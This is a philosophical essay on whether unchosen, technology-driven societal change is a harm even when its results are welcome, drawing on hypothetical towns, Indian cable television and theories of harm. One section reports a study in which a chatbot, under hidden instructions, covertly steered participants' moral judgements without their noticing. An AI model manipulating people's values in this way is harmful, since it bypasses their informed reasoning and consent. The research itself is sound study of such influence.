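# Is Unchosen Societal Change Caused by Technology a Harm, Whichever Way It Goes?

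## The question and what its terms mean

Societal change is a lasting, large-scale shift in a population's institutions, practices or values. New technology often causes such shifts without anyone having proposed them. Engineers design a device, firms sell it, people buy it for their own reasons, and some years later their customs or politics have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes technological development as a result of human choices, though not necessarily the intended result, and notes that the consequences typically emerge only at the level of a whole society, far from the decisions that led to them. Richard Sclove, an American campaigner for public control of technology, argued in Democracy Now!'s *Living Democracy* that cars, air conditioners and television, besides providing transport, cooling and entertainment, together dismantled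 much of community life.

Sclove was complaining about a bad result, and it is less clear what to think when the result is good. The worry that people let technology remake their lives without thinking about it goes back to writers such as Jürgen Habermas and Langdon Winner. Ethics Unwrapped's *Technological Somnambulism* explains that Winner described this as a kind of sleepwalking. The worry does not obviously go away when the results are good. The question is whether change that nobody weighed and chose harms people even when they would welcome where it leads.

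### Two pairs of towns

Two hypothetical towns have the same wealth and habits, and most adults in each travel an hour to work in a city. Cheap and very good video equipment then makes it possible to do nearly all of that work from home. In one town, people argue about the change for two winters. They hold meetings, try the equipment on a few streets, listen to the café owners by the station who stand to lose their trade, and vote to go ahead. In the other town, each household buys the equipment when it suits, and nobody asks what the place will be like once everyone has it.

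Fifteen years later the towns are alike. The commuter trains have stopped, neighbours eat lunch together, the council has more candidates than seats, and people now rank time with friends above a bigger salary. Life has improved equally in both towns, if the standard is how much company people have and how well they run their common affairs.

A second pair of towns gets the same equipment in the same two ways, but with opposite effects. People work at home and then stay there. Clubs close for lack of members, council seats go unfilled, and residents come to value convenience more than company. By the same standard, life has got worse, again equally in both towns.

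| | Life gets better | Life gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Residents debated the change and chose it | Debating town, good result | Debating town, bad result |
| Residents drifted into the change | Drifting town, good result (the test case) | Drifting town, bad result |

The direction of a change is whether it makes things better or worse by a stated standard, and it is what separates the table's two columns. The direction-neutral claim is that non-deliberative change, shown in the lower row, is harmful whether its results are good or bad. In both columns, then, the drifting town suffers a harm that the debating town avoids. The comparison is only between towns in the same column, so someone who accepts the claim need not think that drifting into a good life is worse than choosing a miserable one, or that the harm is equally large in both columns.

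The bad column cannot settle whether drift is itself a harm, because when drift ends badly, it is hard to tell residents' complaints about loneliness from complaints about never having been asked. In a real case, debate might also have prevented the bad result, which is an ordinary reason to prefer debating. It also isn't obvious that drift is the worse way to reach a bad result. The debating town's residents know what they decided and have a procedure for reopening the decision, but they also have themselves to blame for the result.

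The case where the change is welcome removes these complications. If the drifting town has still lost something, the loss must come from the lack of deliberation. If it has lost nothing, the objection to unchosen change is an objection to bad change, combined with a guess that drift produces more of it.

Much writing about the risks of technology covers only harmful changes by design. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts society-wide harms from artificial intelligence (AI) by who built the technology, what the builders expected and what they intended. One class covers effects that turn out "bigger than expected". Its example is a fictional chatbot that gives personal advice, spreads to more than half of people in their twenties, and keeps suggesting that they get some distance from their stressors. Groups of friends leave their jobs and colleges together, education suffers and unemployment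 rises. If the same friends had all gone on to better lives, the story would fall outside the taxonomy, because its decision tree starts with the condition that harm occurs. That limit is reasonable in a study of risks, but the direction-neutral claim, that unchosen change is a harm whichever way it goes, depends on the case where lives improve.

The Swiss canton of Graubünden is a rough real-life counterpart to the debating town. It banned cars from 1900 to 1925, while drivers in the rest of Europe, in Swissinfo's account, were already enjoying the speed. Motorists had to harness oxen or horses to their vehicles at the cantonal border. Ending the ban took nine popular votes, according to Landwehr (2024), in *Graubünden*, though Swiss Spectator's *Graubünden Car Free 1900-1925* counts ten. The latter also reports that the canton had 136 passenger cars in 1925 and roughly 150,000, for 200,000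 inhabitants, in 2020. Even after a quarter of a century of debate, Graubünden now leads in cars per capita, as Steiner (2025) reports in *Graubünden's hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive*.

If only results matter, those votes achieved only a delay. On the direction-neutral claim, they also spared the canton's people a harm that their neighbours suffered. The case is weaker than the invented one, though, because the voters were deciding whether to let cars in, and it is hard to believe that many of them were considering a canton with three cars for every four people. The lecture notes *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life* compare new technologies to social contracts whose terms are revealed only after signing. Even a population that debates a technology for 25 years may accept it without knowing how it will change their society.

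### What makes a change non-deliberative

Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against a course, alone or with others, before settling on it. Writers on democracy often use the word more narrowly. *AI and Democratic Publics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines it as reasoned debate among citizens on matters of common concern. The narrow sense can hide the fact that the drifting town may be full of deliberation. Each household may have agonised over its own purchase, but nobody weighed the purchases as a whole. A change is non-deliberative when no collective weighing of reasons brought it about or approved it, whatever individuals decided.

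This differs from being unintended. Suppose the firm that sold the video equipment had planned all along to empty the trains. The firm intended the change, and its directors may have deliberated at length, but the people whose lives changed took no part. The weighing therefore has to include those people or someone who answers to them. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) describes a similar situation, in which technology companies make many important decisions about AI out of sight of the public and even of governments. Conversely, a parliament may debate a law for a year and produce effects that no member foresaw. Whether those unintended effects count as deliberated depends on how close they were to anything the members discussed.

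Being unchosen is also different from being undemocratic. Amish communities, the Christian farming groups in North America known for their caution about machines, often try a technology for a while before deciding on it. According to Ethics Unwrapped, they found that a telephone in every home disrupted face-to-face contact, so they installed a single one in the centre of the community for emergencies. They adopted solar power quickly because it suited their values. MIT Technology Review reports that each bishop allows experiments and then decides whether to permit the innovation under the community's oral rules, so the community deliberates but does not settle the matter by popular vote. A decision can also be democratic with little deliberation, as in a snap referendum on the video equipment where everybody votes and nobody has thought about it.

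Control is also distinct from deliberation. The firm with the costed plan may steer the change closely without any public weighing. A population may also deliberate carefully about something it can no longer steer, as a town might if it held its first meeting after the last train had run. The technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980 why this happens, in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's development, society has more power over the outcome but cannot predict it. By the time people understand the consequences, the technology is embedded and investors have interests to defend.

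Deliberation is therefore a matter of degree. It can vary in the number of participants, how well informed they are, the range of options they have and how much their conclusion influences events. Sclove described Danish panels in which 15 ordinary people spent a couple of weekends being briefed, cross-examined experts who disagreed with one another, and announced their conclusions to the national press. After one panel, parliament prohibited food irradiation except for dry spices. Very few Danes took part, but they were well informed and parliament listened. Graubünden had far more participants, who probably knew far less about the way of life that eventually followed, so there is no obvious way to rank the two cases.

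The direction-neutral claim faces a difficulty because deliberation comes in degrees. If the harm grows as deliberation shrinks, then every change does some harm, because no population has ever weighed a change completely, and the complaint against the drifting town applies to every change in history. If instead the harm disappears above some threshold of deliberation, somebody has to say where that threshold is. It can't be the informed consent of everyone affected. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson warned that such a rule for technological risks could produce a "society of stalemates", since one refusal would stop anything. The towns avoid the problem because they are extreme cases, but most real changes fall somewhere in between.

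### Three senses of "welcome"

Saying that people would welcome a change means judging it by their values. If the change alters those values, there is more than one set to judge it by, including the values they held before the change and those they hold after.

A change is welcome beforehand if it is desirable by the values people held before it, welcome afterwards if it is desirable by the values they hold once it has happened, and welcome on reflection if it is desirable by the values they would hold after informed thought. Whether a change is welcome in any of these senses is separate from its direction, meaning whether it makes life better or worse by the stated standard. In the mirror pair, residents who have come to rank convenience above company may tell a surveyor that they like the new arrangement very much. The change is then welcome afterwards, even though life is worse by the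 stated standard.

People's approval after a change is the easiest kind to observe and the easiest to distrust, because the change may have produced it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if an AI system's own operation forms people's preferences, satisfying those preferences shapes people rather than serving them. New technology can also unsettle the concepts people would use to judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of social media, which have unsettled the idea of meaningful social interaction. People also disagree about whether a change in their values is a harm at all. Critch and Russell remark that some users might endorse an AI system changing their core values, while others would find the idea horrific.

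Approval beforehand is free of that suspicion, but it may rest on ignorance. Before the equipment came, the townspeople cared more about salaries than about lunch with the neighbours, and many of them might have turned down the life they now enjoy. Approval on reflection is meant to correct for ignorance without relying on preferences the technology has shaped. A concurring note in the appendix of *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), a paper on using structured public discussion to guide AI, describes a similar aim: finding out what people truly want "given sufficient context". But nobody can simply look up what people would think after informed reflection. Their conclusions may also depend on where they start. A commuter from before the change and a home worker from after it could both reflect carefully on the same facts and still disagree.

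The example of the towns gives some evidence about what people would approve on reflection, though only because of how the example is set up. Residents of the debating town approved the change after two winters of argument, and the drifting town began with more or less the same people, so the drifters would probably have approved on reflection too. This does not show that they would have approved beforehand, since the argument may have changed the debaters' minds.

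The hardest test for the direction-neutral claim is a town that drifts into a change that is welcome in all three senses. If a critic finds harm only where the residents would have refused the change beforehand, that harm comes from overriding people's values. It may be serious, but it is narrower than the harm of not deliberating.

Residents of a drifting town might also debate a change only after it has happened, and approve it. If they could really have rejected it, they have now weighed it collectively, and the change stops being non-deliberative at that point. Merely being content with the result is not enough.

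### Four versions of the claim

"Harmful" can bear several meanings here, and a good argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The strongest version of the claim is that non-deliberative change is always harmful overall, meaning that it leaves people worse off after all its benefits and harms are counted. A single counterexample would refute it. Suppose the drifting town's new habits added ten healthy years to every life. A defender would have to say that the lack of debate outweighed those years. Only an argument that deliberation takes priority over all other goods, in any amount, could support that, and the residents seem unlikely to accept such an argument.

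A more modest version is that such change is always harmful in one respect. On this version, the drifting town's residents have been harmed, but the benefits may well outweigh that harm, so the ten extra years are no objection. The defender must still identify something that is worse in somebody's life because the debate never took place, when everything else about the two towns is equal. Whether there is any such thing depends on a theory of harm. A defender who can name only the worse results that drift might have had is defending a different version.

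On that version, non-deliberative change is always risky. Supporting this claim would require largely empirical evidence that populations that drift end up badly more often, or more severely, than populations that debate. General uncertainty about the future is not enough. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, write that it is "far from clear" whether AI's long-lasting effects will be positive or negative for humanity, but populations that debate face that uncertainty too. Whether anyone has a grievance when the change turns out well depends on how the risk is judged. The traditional criterion in risk analysis accepts a risk when the expected benefits outweigh the expected losses, so imposing such a risk gives nobody a grievance, even if it turns out badly. Other philosophers judge the imposing of a risk by whether it infringes the autonomy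 of the person exposed, or leaves that person under someone's arbitrary power. By those tests, imposing a risk can be objectionable even when all goes well, but the objection is then to the infringement or the domination and doesn't depend on the odds.

The last version replaces "harm" with "wrong". A wrong is a breach of what is owed to someone, and it may leave that person no worse off, as when a trespasser crosses a garden and damages nothing. Perhaps people are owed a say in large changes to their shared life, and the drifting town's residents never had one. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues similarly that even a technically correct decision by an AI system loses its legitimacy, the property that makes power over people rightful, without due process.

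This version has to rest on an account of what people owe one another, and that account must identify who failed to meet an obligation. This is fairly easy for the firm with its costed plan but harder for the drifting town, where each household bought equipment it was entitled to buy and no one was in charge of the total. Political theorists call a version of this the problem of many hands, in which knowledge and control are spread over so many people that responsibility is hard to assign to any of them. Either the town's residents wronged one another by failing to call a meeting, or their council wronged them by failing to call one, or what happened was unfortunate but nobody wronged anyone.

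## How technology changes a society without anyone deciding it

When a household in the drifting town buys video equipment, it is choosing how to get its work done. Lunch with the neighbours comes later as a by-product, and so does the belief that lunch matters more than salary. Moral beliefs can change in the same way. A change in morality here means a change in what people believe is good or obligatory and in how they act on it, whether or not they are right. Technology is never the only cause, because religion, law and ordinary argument also change morals, but it can contribute in at least six ways.

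### Six routes from a device to a moral belief

Some devices give people options they did not have before. The mechanical ventilator let doctors keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, and so preserve organs that surgeons would previously have lost. This raised the new question of whether doctors may keep someone's body going for the sake of a donation. Most ethicists came to accept the practice, though they preferred prior consent, and medicine acquired a new definition of death.

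A device can also change the risks of an existing option. By some estimates, effective contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from over 85 per cent to under 5 per cent, and the taboo on sex outside marriage lost much of its force. Less predictably, the stigma of having a child outside marriage then weakened too, though people weren't deciding that when they used contraception. The economist Marina Adshade argues that some of the people who followed the new norm used no contraception, or had it fail, and as more unmarried people had children, it came to seem ordinary.

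Transport and communications let people form relationships they could not otherwise have had. A gay teenager from a conservative village can move to a city and find friends and partners. People who deal regularly with distant strangers also tend to apply moral rules to more people. But a larger pool of possible partners may leave some people with nobody who chooses them.

Technology can change what people in existing relationships expect of one another. On one account, washing machines and ready-made meals freed so many hours that women could take jobs outside the home, and others then began to expect them to. Sceptics reply that owning a machine raised the standard of cleanliness, so women did more washing and stayed home to do it. The accounts differ on who gained, but in both an appliance changed a wife's duties.

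Technology can also shift power. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealerships, where salespeople used to pressure customers who knew little about cars and could not easily compare prices. Once sales moved to the internet and the telephone, customers could check other dealers and hang up on anyone unpleasant. Barley found that the salespeople became more honest.

Technology can also change a society by changing what people notice. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that obstetric ultrasound changed pregnancy by showing the foetus as a separate being and a possible patient, so that expectant parents who see a worrying measurement face a decision that earlier parents never had. The image affects people differently. It probably strengthens the conviction of someone who already regards the foetus as a child, while someone else may see a patient whom doctors can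 treat.

A single product can work along all six routes at once, as the smartphone does. The cases differ in how much public debate there was. The ventilator set off an argument among ethicists, but nobody debated how honest car salespeople should be. The change came about because their old tricks stopped working. It was small and welcome, and customers probably didn't mind that nobody had consulted them.

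### When the values themselves change

The American pragmatist John Dewey thought of values as something like tools. People carry them over from earlier experience and try them on new situations, where they may not work. Philosophers of technology have built an account of value change on this idea. It starts with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which something feels wrong but nobody can yet say what the problem is. People then inquire into it by trying out the values they already have, reinterpreting them where they don't fit, and acting on the result.

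Google Glass, the glasses with a built-in camera that Google introduced in 2013, created a situation of this kind. Google promised wearers control over their own data. That idea of privacy didn't help the other people in the restaurant or the locker room, who could not tell whether the camera was running. They began to describe privacy in other terms, such as the ordinary courtesy strangers show by taking no notice of one another. Value dynamism is the account's term for a reinterpretation limited to the case at hand.

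Value adaptation occurs when the new reading spreads and changes how people understand the value in general. The early internet rewarded remembering everything. Then a teacher could lose a job over an old photograph with bottles in it, and someone who had served a sentence long ago could find the conviction at the top of a page of search results. In 2014, after many disputes of this sort, the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a right to be forgotten in a case against Google. A British law of 1974 already allowed people to leave some convictions behind them, so one could also describe the ruling as re-establishing an old balance.

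Value emergence, the appearance of a value that is not just a revision of an older one, is rarer. The word "sustainability" goes back to 1713, when Germans were worried about replenishing their forests, but it became a general standard for judging human activity only after the industrial damage and technological disasters of the twentieth century. People may also keep all their values but rank them differently. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health and safety gained importance relative to privacy and economic welfare, and some of that shift later reversed.

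On this account, a device changes values indirectly, by creating a situation that people think about and change their values in response to. That thinking may or may not reach a public body. The right to be forgotten went through a court, but the new ways of talking about privacy around Google Glass developed without one.

If Dewey is roughly right that inquiry begins with unease, welcome changes are the most likely to go unexamined. When a new arrangement is pleasant and conflicts with nothing people already believe, nothing prompts them to inquire.

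### How private choices add up

When telephones were attached to walls, anyone who left the house was out of reach and did not have to explain why. Now that most people carry a phone, a person who prefers to be unreachable has to defend that preference. Other people have made being unreachable harder to choose by buying mobile phones.

Suppose 100 residents of the drifting town take the train to the city. The train costs £1,000 a day to run and the riders share the cost equally, so the fare is £10 when all 100 ride. Each values a day at the office at £30 before the fare, or £20 after it. The video equipment then lets them work at home. After paying for the equipment, ten value a day at home at £21, ten at £19, ten at £18, ten at £16 and sixty at £14.

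At the start, only the ten people keenest to stay home have a reason to switch. The first to leave the train gains £1 a day, and the £10 he used to pay is split among the other 99, at about ten pence each, which is too little to change anyone's plans. Once all ten have left, the fare is £11.11 and a day at the office is worth only £18.89, so the people who value home at £19 are better off leaving too. That raises the fare again for everyone who remains.

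| Who switches | Riders before they switch | Fare | Worth of commuting | Worth of staying home | Gain or loss against the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keenest 10 | 100 | £10.00 | £20.00 | £21 | +£1 |
| Next 10 | 90 | £11.11 | £18.89 | £19 | −£1 |
| Next 10 | 80 | £12.50 | £17.50 | £18 | −£2 |
| Next 10 | 70 | £14.29 | £15.71 | £16 | −£4 |
| Last 60 | 60 | £16.67 | £13.33 | £14 | −£6 |

Everyone in the table thought about the choice and took the better option available at the time. By the end, the train has stopped, 90 of the 100 residents are worse off than at the start, and the residents together have lost £420 a day. If they had met beforehand and foreseen this, they would presumably have voted 90 to 10 to keep the train. Each of the other 90 could even have paid the ten enthusiasts about 12 pence a day in total to stay on it.

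Another version of the example is the same except that neighbours start eating lunch together once the whole town is at home, which everyone values at £8 a day. Residents make the same purchases as before, because nobody can count on the lunches while the neighbours are still taking the train. All 100 residents end up better off than they began, the keenest by £9 a day and the least keen by £2. The gain played no more part in anyone's decision than the loss did in the earlier version. So a good outcome is no evidence that anybody chose the change.

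The example leaves out a lot. Real commuters might foresee the end of the service, and a real railway might run shorter trains. It also assumes that people's valuations stay fixed as the town changes, which is doubtful if technology changes values in the ways just described.

The economist Robin Hanson gave talks about *The Age of Em*, his forecast of a society of computer-emulated minds. In Overcoming Bias' *No One Rules The World*, he recalls people asking how such a future could happen if most people today would say no to it. He thinks they assume that social outcomes are a weighted average of what individuals want, so an outcome most people dislike either can't happen or will be reversed by a revolution. The first version of the railway example is a counterexample, because the train closes even though the average resident prefers the original arrangement by £4.20 a day.

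Hanson attributes unchosen change to the difficulty of coordination. People only dimly understand their options, and even when they do, it is easier to act locally for local ends. The large organisations that might act for everyone are often weak, expensive and out of control. He writes that technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, whatever the rest of the world thought, and that people sometimes like the result and sometimes don't.

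This claim is about how outcomes come about, and by itself it gives no reason to call them harmful. It also has exceptions, which Hanson's "mostly" allows for. Graubünden's voters kept cars out for a quarter of a century, and Amish communities still turn some machines away. Both exceptions come from small places where people could find out fairly easily what their neighbours were doing.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that one party may have control when another does not. Each commuter sets a goal and achieves it, but the town never sets one. Chin and colleagues count a group's inability to come together and choose goals as one way to lose control, so by their definition the town lacks control even in the version with the lunches, where everyone is better off.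 They think AI could cause such losses well short of superintelligence, and that the potential for them has existed for a long time.

### Cable television in Indian villages

A real case is a better test than invented figures of whether unchosen change can be welcome. In rural India, cable television spread quickly and brought programmes showing ways of life quite unlike those of the village. In *The Power of TV*, the economists Jensen and Oster (2009) studied what happened to the position of women in the villages that cable reached.

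Jensen and Oster used panel data, which follow the same respondents over time, to compare changes in attitudes across villages. If attitudes move after cable arrives in one village and do not move in the same way elsewhere, cable is a plausible cause. Simply comparing villages with and without cable would have been misleading, because the places that get cable early may well be richer or closer to a town. The design's weakness is that villages getting cable might already have been changing faster than the rest, but Jensen and Oster argue that earlier trends do not explain their results.

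After villages gained cable, people thought wife beating acceptable in fewer situations and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy, according to *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), a summary by NBER, the American research organisation that issued the working paper. Measures of women's autonomy also improved. Fertility fell, mainly because women left longer gaps between births. Jensen and Oster equate some of these effects with the difference associated with about five years of education, and they found that rural attitudes to gender moved much closer to urban ones.

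The attitudes are self-reported, and a person who watches a lot of television may learn which answer sounds respectable without changing her mind about domestic violence. Birth spacing is harder to explain in that way. The working paper reported that more girls enrolled in school, but the published version, *The Power of TV*, describes the evidence on enrolment as only "suggestive" and ties it to younger children. Vegard Iversen and Richard Palmer-Jones have also carried out a replication of the study, which the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) lists as complete in its entry for *The Power of TV*. The argument here depends only on the main result, that cable improved attitudes to women and lowered fertility, and not on the exact size of the effect.

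If that result stands, the villages are much like the drifting town, but with a good outcome. Households presumably subscribed to watch the programmes, and operators presumably wanted subscribers. Probably neither meant to reduce tolerance of wife beating. Many readers will be glad that it fell, which makes this a harder case for the direction-neutral claim than stories about loneliness and smartphones. Someone who accepts the claim has to say that the women of these villages were harmed, at least in one respect, because there was no collective weighing of reasons before the improvement.

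It is less clear that the change was welcome in every sense. A couple who wanted another son, and who thought a husband entitled to hit his wife, would hardly have approved beforehand of a device that weakened both attitudes. If they approved afterwards, their approval would rest on attitudes that television had helped to form. Approval on reflection seems more likely, particularly among the women, but the study did not measure it. The villages are therefore not quite the hardest test case, which would be an unchosen change that people welcome beforehand, afterwards and on reflection.

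A defender of the claim that unchosen change is a harm whichever way it goes can point out that the villagers moved towards the attitudes of the cities only because of what was being broadcast, and that programmes with the opposite message might have moved them just as easily in the opposite direction. But the norms that cable displaced probably did not come from deliberation either, and certainly not from deliberation in which women had an equal voice. If the absence of deliberation is a harm, the women were already suffering it before cable arrived, and it is not obvious that television added to it.

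### A feed and a chatbot

Researchers can assign AI systems to people at random, which Jensen and Oster could not do with cable. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a study of active American users of X (formerly Twitter). In the summer of 2023, users could choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and a feed that an algorithm selected and ordered. The researchers paid people to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

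About three-quarters had started on the algorithmic feed because it was the default. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, and of turning it off for the other 3,760 or so.

Turning the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. Among those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25.2 per cent regarded the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, against 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shares with an unfavourable view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, were 40.9 and 33.4 per cent respectively. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This is a small effect, enough to move somebody from the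 middle of the range to about the 55th percentile. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these opinions, and neither switch changed people's party allegiance or their hostility to the other party.

The asymmetry probably arises because people choose to follow accounts the algorithm shows them, and those follows remain when it is turned off. This is a small example of unchosen change. A browser extension recorded what some participants would have seen under each setting. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about a fifth more conservative posts, 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. People newly exposed to it started following conservative activists. When Gauthier and colleagues compared what the participants' chronological feeds would contain, those of the newly exposed group had 60 per cent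 more posts from conservative accounts.

The evidence for persistence is indirect, however, because nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The researchers infer a lasting effect by comparing one group with another that had chosen a different feed beforehand, and they accept that unmeasured differences between the groups, such as a desire for control, may explain part of the gap. Democrats hardly moved, so the overall result comes mainly from Republicans and independents. The University of St.Gallen suggests in a statement that political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

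It is also unclear whether anyone at the company wanted this result. An earlier study found that the platform's algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing posts years before Elon Musk bought the company. That could be a by-product of ranking posts for engagement, though Gauthier and colleagues say that effects of this kind depend on an owner's preferences.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could shift people's moral judgements. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong and averaging about 23 years old, rated eight short scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one scene, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly; in another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each rating, the participant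 talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again. For four scenes, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue for a lower rating if the first was above 5 and a higher one if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Among the 47 people who answered again two weeks later, the average rating for scenes the chatbot had tried to excuse fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. The average for scenes it had tried to condemn rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though only 26 people had given any rating low enough to count. Teng and colleagues report standardised effects of about 0.7 to 1.6 immediately afterwards and about 1.0 to above 2 after two weeks, which are large by the usual conventions. Ratings of the control scenes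 barely changed. There was no consistent effect on opinions about how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved.

The abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the immediate and later ratings were not statistically significant. Another problem is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which is where ratings drift on their own. Someone who gives an unusually high or low rating once will tend to give one closer to the middle next time, whatever happens in between. One of the study's main measures makes this problem worse because it counts movement towards the middle in the persuasion scenes but only net upward movement in the control scenes, where the upward and downward drifts cancel out.

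Teng and colleagues checked for this problem by splitting the control scenes into high-rated and low-rated ones. Ratings of the control scenes did not change over the five minutes of conversation, while the other ratings did, which is decent evidence of an immediate effect. But by the two-week follow-up, ratings of the high-rated control scenes had fallen too, so some of what looks like lasting persuasion would probably have happened even after a conversation about something unrelated, such as cats.

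The chatbot was instructed to ask people for their reasons, offer comparisons and raise considerations they might have missed, without revealing which way it was steering them. Its users were therefore deliberating, in the broad sense of the word. They rated it about as likeable and convincing as the neutral chatbot, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they did not notice the attempt to influence them. So a moral belief can change through a good deal of reasoning, but in a direction that somebody else chose.

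Neither experiment can show what happens to a whole society. In the railway example, the damage came from each person's decision changing everyone else's situation. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people leaves everyone else's feeds mostly unchanged, so it misses any effect that depends on a whole population using the same system. That effect could be larger than the one measured if people who share a feed reinforce one another, or smaller if they argue back.

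Teng and colleagues cite an estimated 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and worry that subtle influences could accumulate. Whether they would depends on which way the chatbots push people. Following the researchers' instructions, the chatbot in their study pushed lenient people towards strictness and strict people towards leniency. A society that used it would end up with more uniform judgements, but not necessarily stricter or more lenient ones. Jensen and Oster's study is more relevant to the question because when cable reached a village, people could also discuss the programmes with their neighbours, and the changes the economists measured included any effects of those conversations.

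## What counts as harm when people and their values change too

Women in the Indian villages that cable television reached seem to have gained from it. Anyone who claims that the lack of a debate also harmed them needs an account of harm, and philosophers disagree on one. Beckers and colleagues quote Ben Bradley, who reviewed the attempts in 2012 and found "a mess". But much of the disagreement is about unusual cases. The accounts agree more than Bradley's verdict suggests about a town where life gets better without the residents having chosen the change.

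### Better off than when?

On the most widely discussed account, which is comparative, an event harms someone overall if and only if she would have been better off without it. In *Harm* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Hanna makes this precise by comparing her life with the event to her life in the closest possible world where it does not occur, which is roughly the world most like the actual one except that the event is missing. The size of the harm is her well-being in that world minus her well-being in the actual one, and a negative result means a benefit.

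Suppose everyone in the drifting town had a wellbeing score of 60 before the video equipment arrived and 75 fifteen years later, on a scale where zero is a life only just worth living. To judge whether the change harmed them, we also need a baseline to subtract from 75, and the answer depends on where that baseline comes from.

| What would have happened otherwise | Well-being in that case | Well-being now | Effect of what really happened |
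|---|---|---|---|
| The equipment never arrives | 60 | 75 | Benefit of 15 |
| Residents debate it and vote no | 60 | 75 | Benefit of 15 |
| Residents debate it, vote yes and end up with the same life | 75 | 75 | None |
| The same, but taking part is worth 2 in itself | 77 | 75 | Harm of 2 |
| Residents debate it, vote yes and save the morning train | 80 | 75 | Harm of 5 |

If the debate would have led to the same life and has no value of its own, the residents lost nothing by missing it. Likewise, if life in the mirror town has fallen to 45 and a debate would also have ended at 45, the equipment left everyone 15 points worse off, and missing the debate did them no further harm. If a debate would have saved the morning train, the drift did harm the residents, but the harm is the loss of the train, so this is an ordinary complaint about the result.

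The definition doesn't specify which event to remove. If the switch to home working hadn't happened, the town would presumably have kept its old way of life and its trains. If we remove only the lack of debate before the switch, the town would have had whatever debate it was likely to hold, which might have been a meeting of thirty people. People can easily confuse these comparisons and judge the actual drift against an ideal debate that nobody was going to organise.

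Treating the lack of a debate as an event is awkward in any case. If failing to hold a meeting can harm people, so can failing to build them a swimming pool, and a council would constantly be harming its residents by not providing everything they might have enjoyed. Hanna defends the comparative account against this problem of omissions, but De Villiers-Botha argues in another paper called *Harm* (2018) that his defence fails. She traces the trouble to the account's supposed neutrality between theories of well-being. She thinks this neutrality is an illusion, because people already rely on ideas about well-being when they judge whether something was a harm. If she is right, the missing pool may not count as a harm because the residents were doing well enough without one. A missing debate would count as a harm only if a person needs to have a say for her life to go well.

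Whether missing out on self-government is a harm depends on the theory of well-being. If well-being is pleasant experience, two winters of meetings may have left people worse off. If it is getting what one wants, only the residents who wanted a say lost anything. If some things are good for people whether or not they want them, self-government could be one, and everyone in the drifting town would have missed out on it. That would be a harm in one respect, but it would not show that the drift was harmful overall, because a debate that ended in a no vote would have left the residents at 62, well below their current 75.

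Even the loss of 2 points is hard to attribute to the equipment. If deciding things together is good for people whatever they decide, the drifting town could have made up the loss by spending the same two winters debating a bypass. A defender could answer that the benefit comes only from deciding matters that shape how everybody lives. That may be true, but it is a substantial claim about the good life, and the comparative account doesn't support it.

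The account has another known weakness, which appears when a second cause would have produced the same effect as the first. If one firm had not sold the equipment, a competitor would have sold it a month later, so the firm made hardly any difference to anyone, even in the town where life got worse. Daniel Immerman writes in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that this problem has led some philosophers to suggest abandoning the notion of harm altogether. He defends a different comparison, between what happened and nothing of the kind happening. Residents of the worse-off town can then say the firm harmed them, but residents of the better-off town still can't, because they would have stayed at 60 if nothing had happened.

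Comparing the drifting town's residents with how they were before, instead of with how they would have been in another history, doesn't show a harm either. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (2022), Charlotte Unruh defends the unfashionable view that a person suffers a harm when she is worse off than she was before, and considers it alongside the view that being badly off is itself a harm. The residents are better off than they were, and at 75 they are not badly off. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg propose that a harm is a negative influence on well-being. The influence here was positive, unless missing the debate counts as a separate negative influence, which again depends on whether taking part is good for people.

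### Thwarted interests and thwarted wills

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, a paper on regulating AI, adopts his definition and counts breaches of rights as harms under it. Feinberg's view is comparative. Michael Rabenberg, in the paper *Harm*, lists him as an influential defender of judging harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

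Dividing a life into interests does help the defender, though. A resident of the drifting town may have separate interests in company, income and having a say over the place where she lives. The drift can advance the first two and set back the third, and we can identify that loss even if her overall well-being is high. The "harm in one respect" version needs to separate losses from gains in this way.

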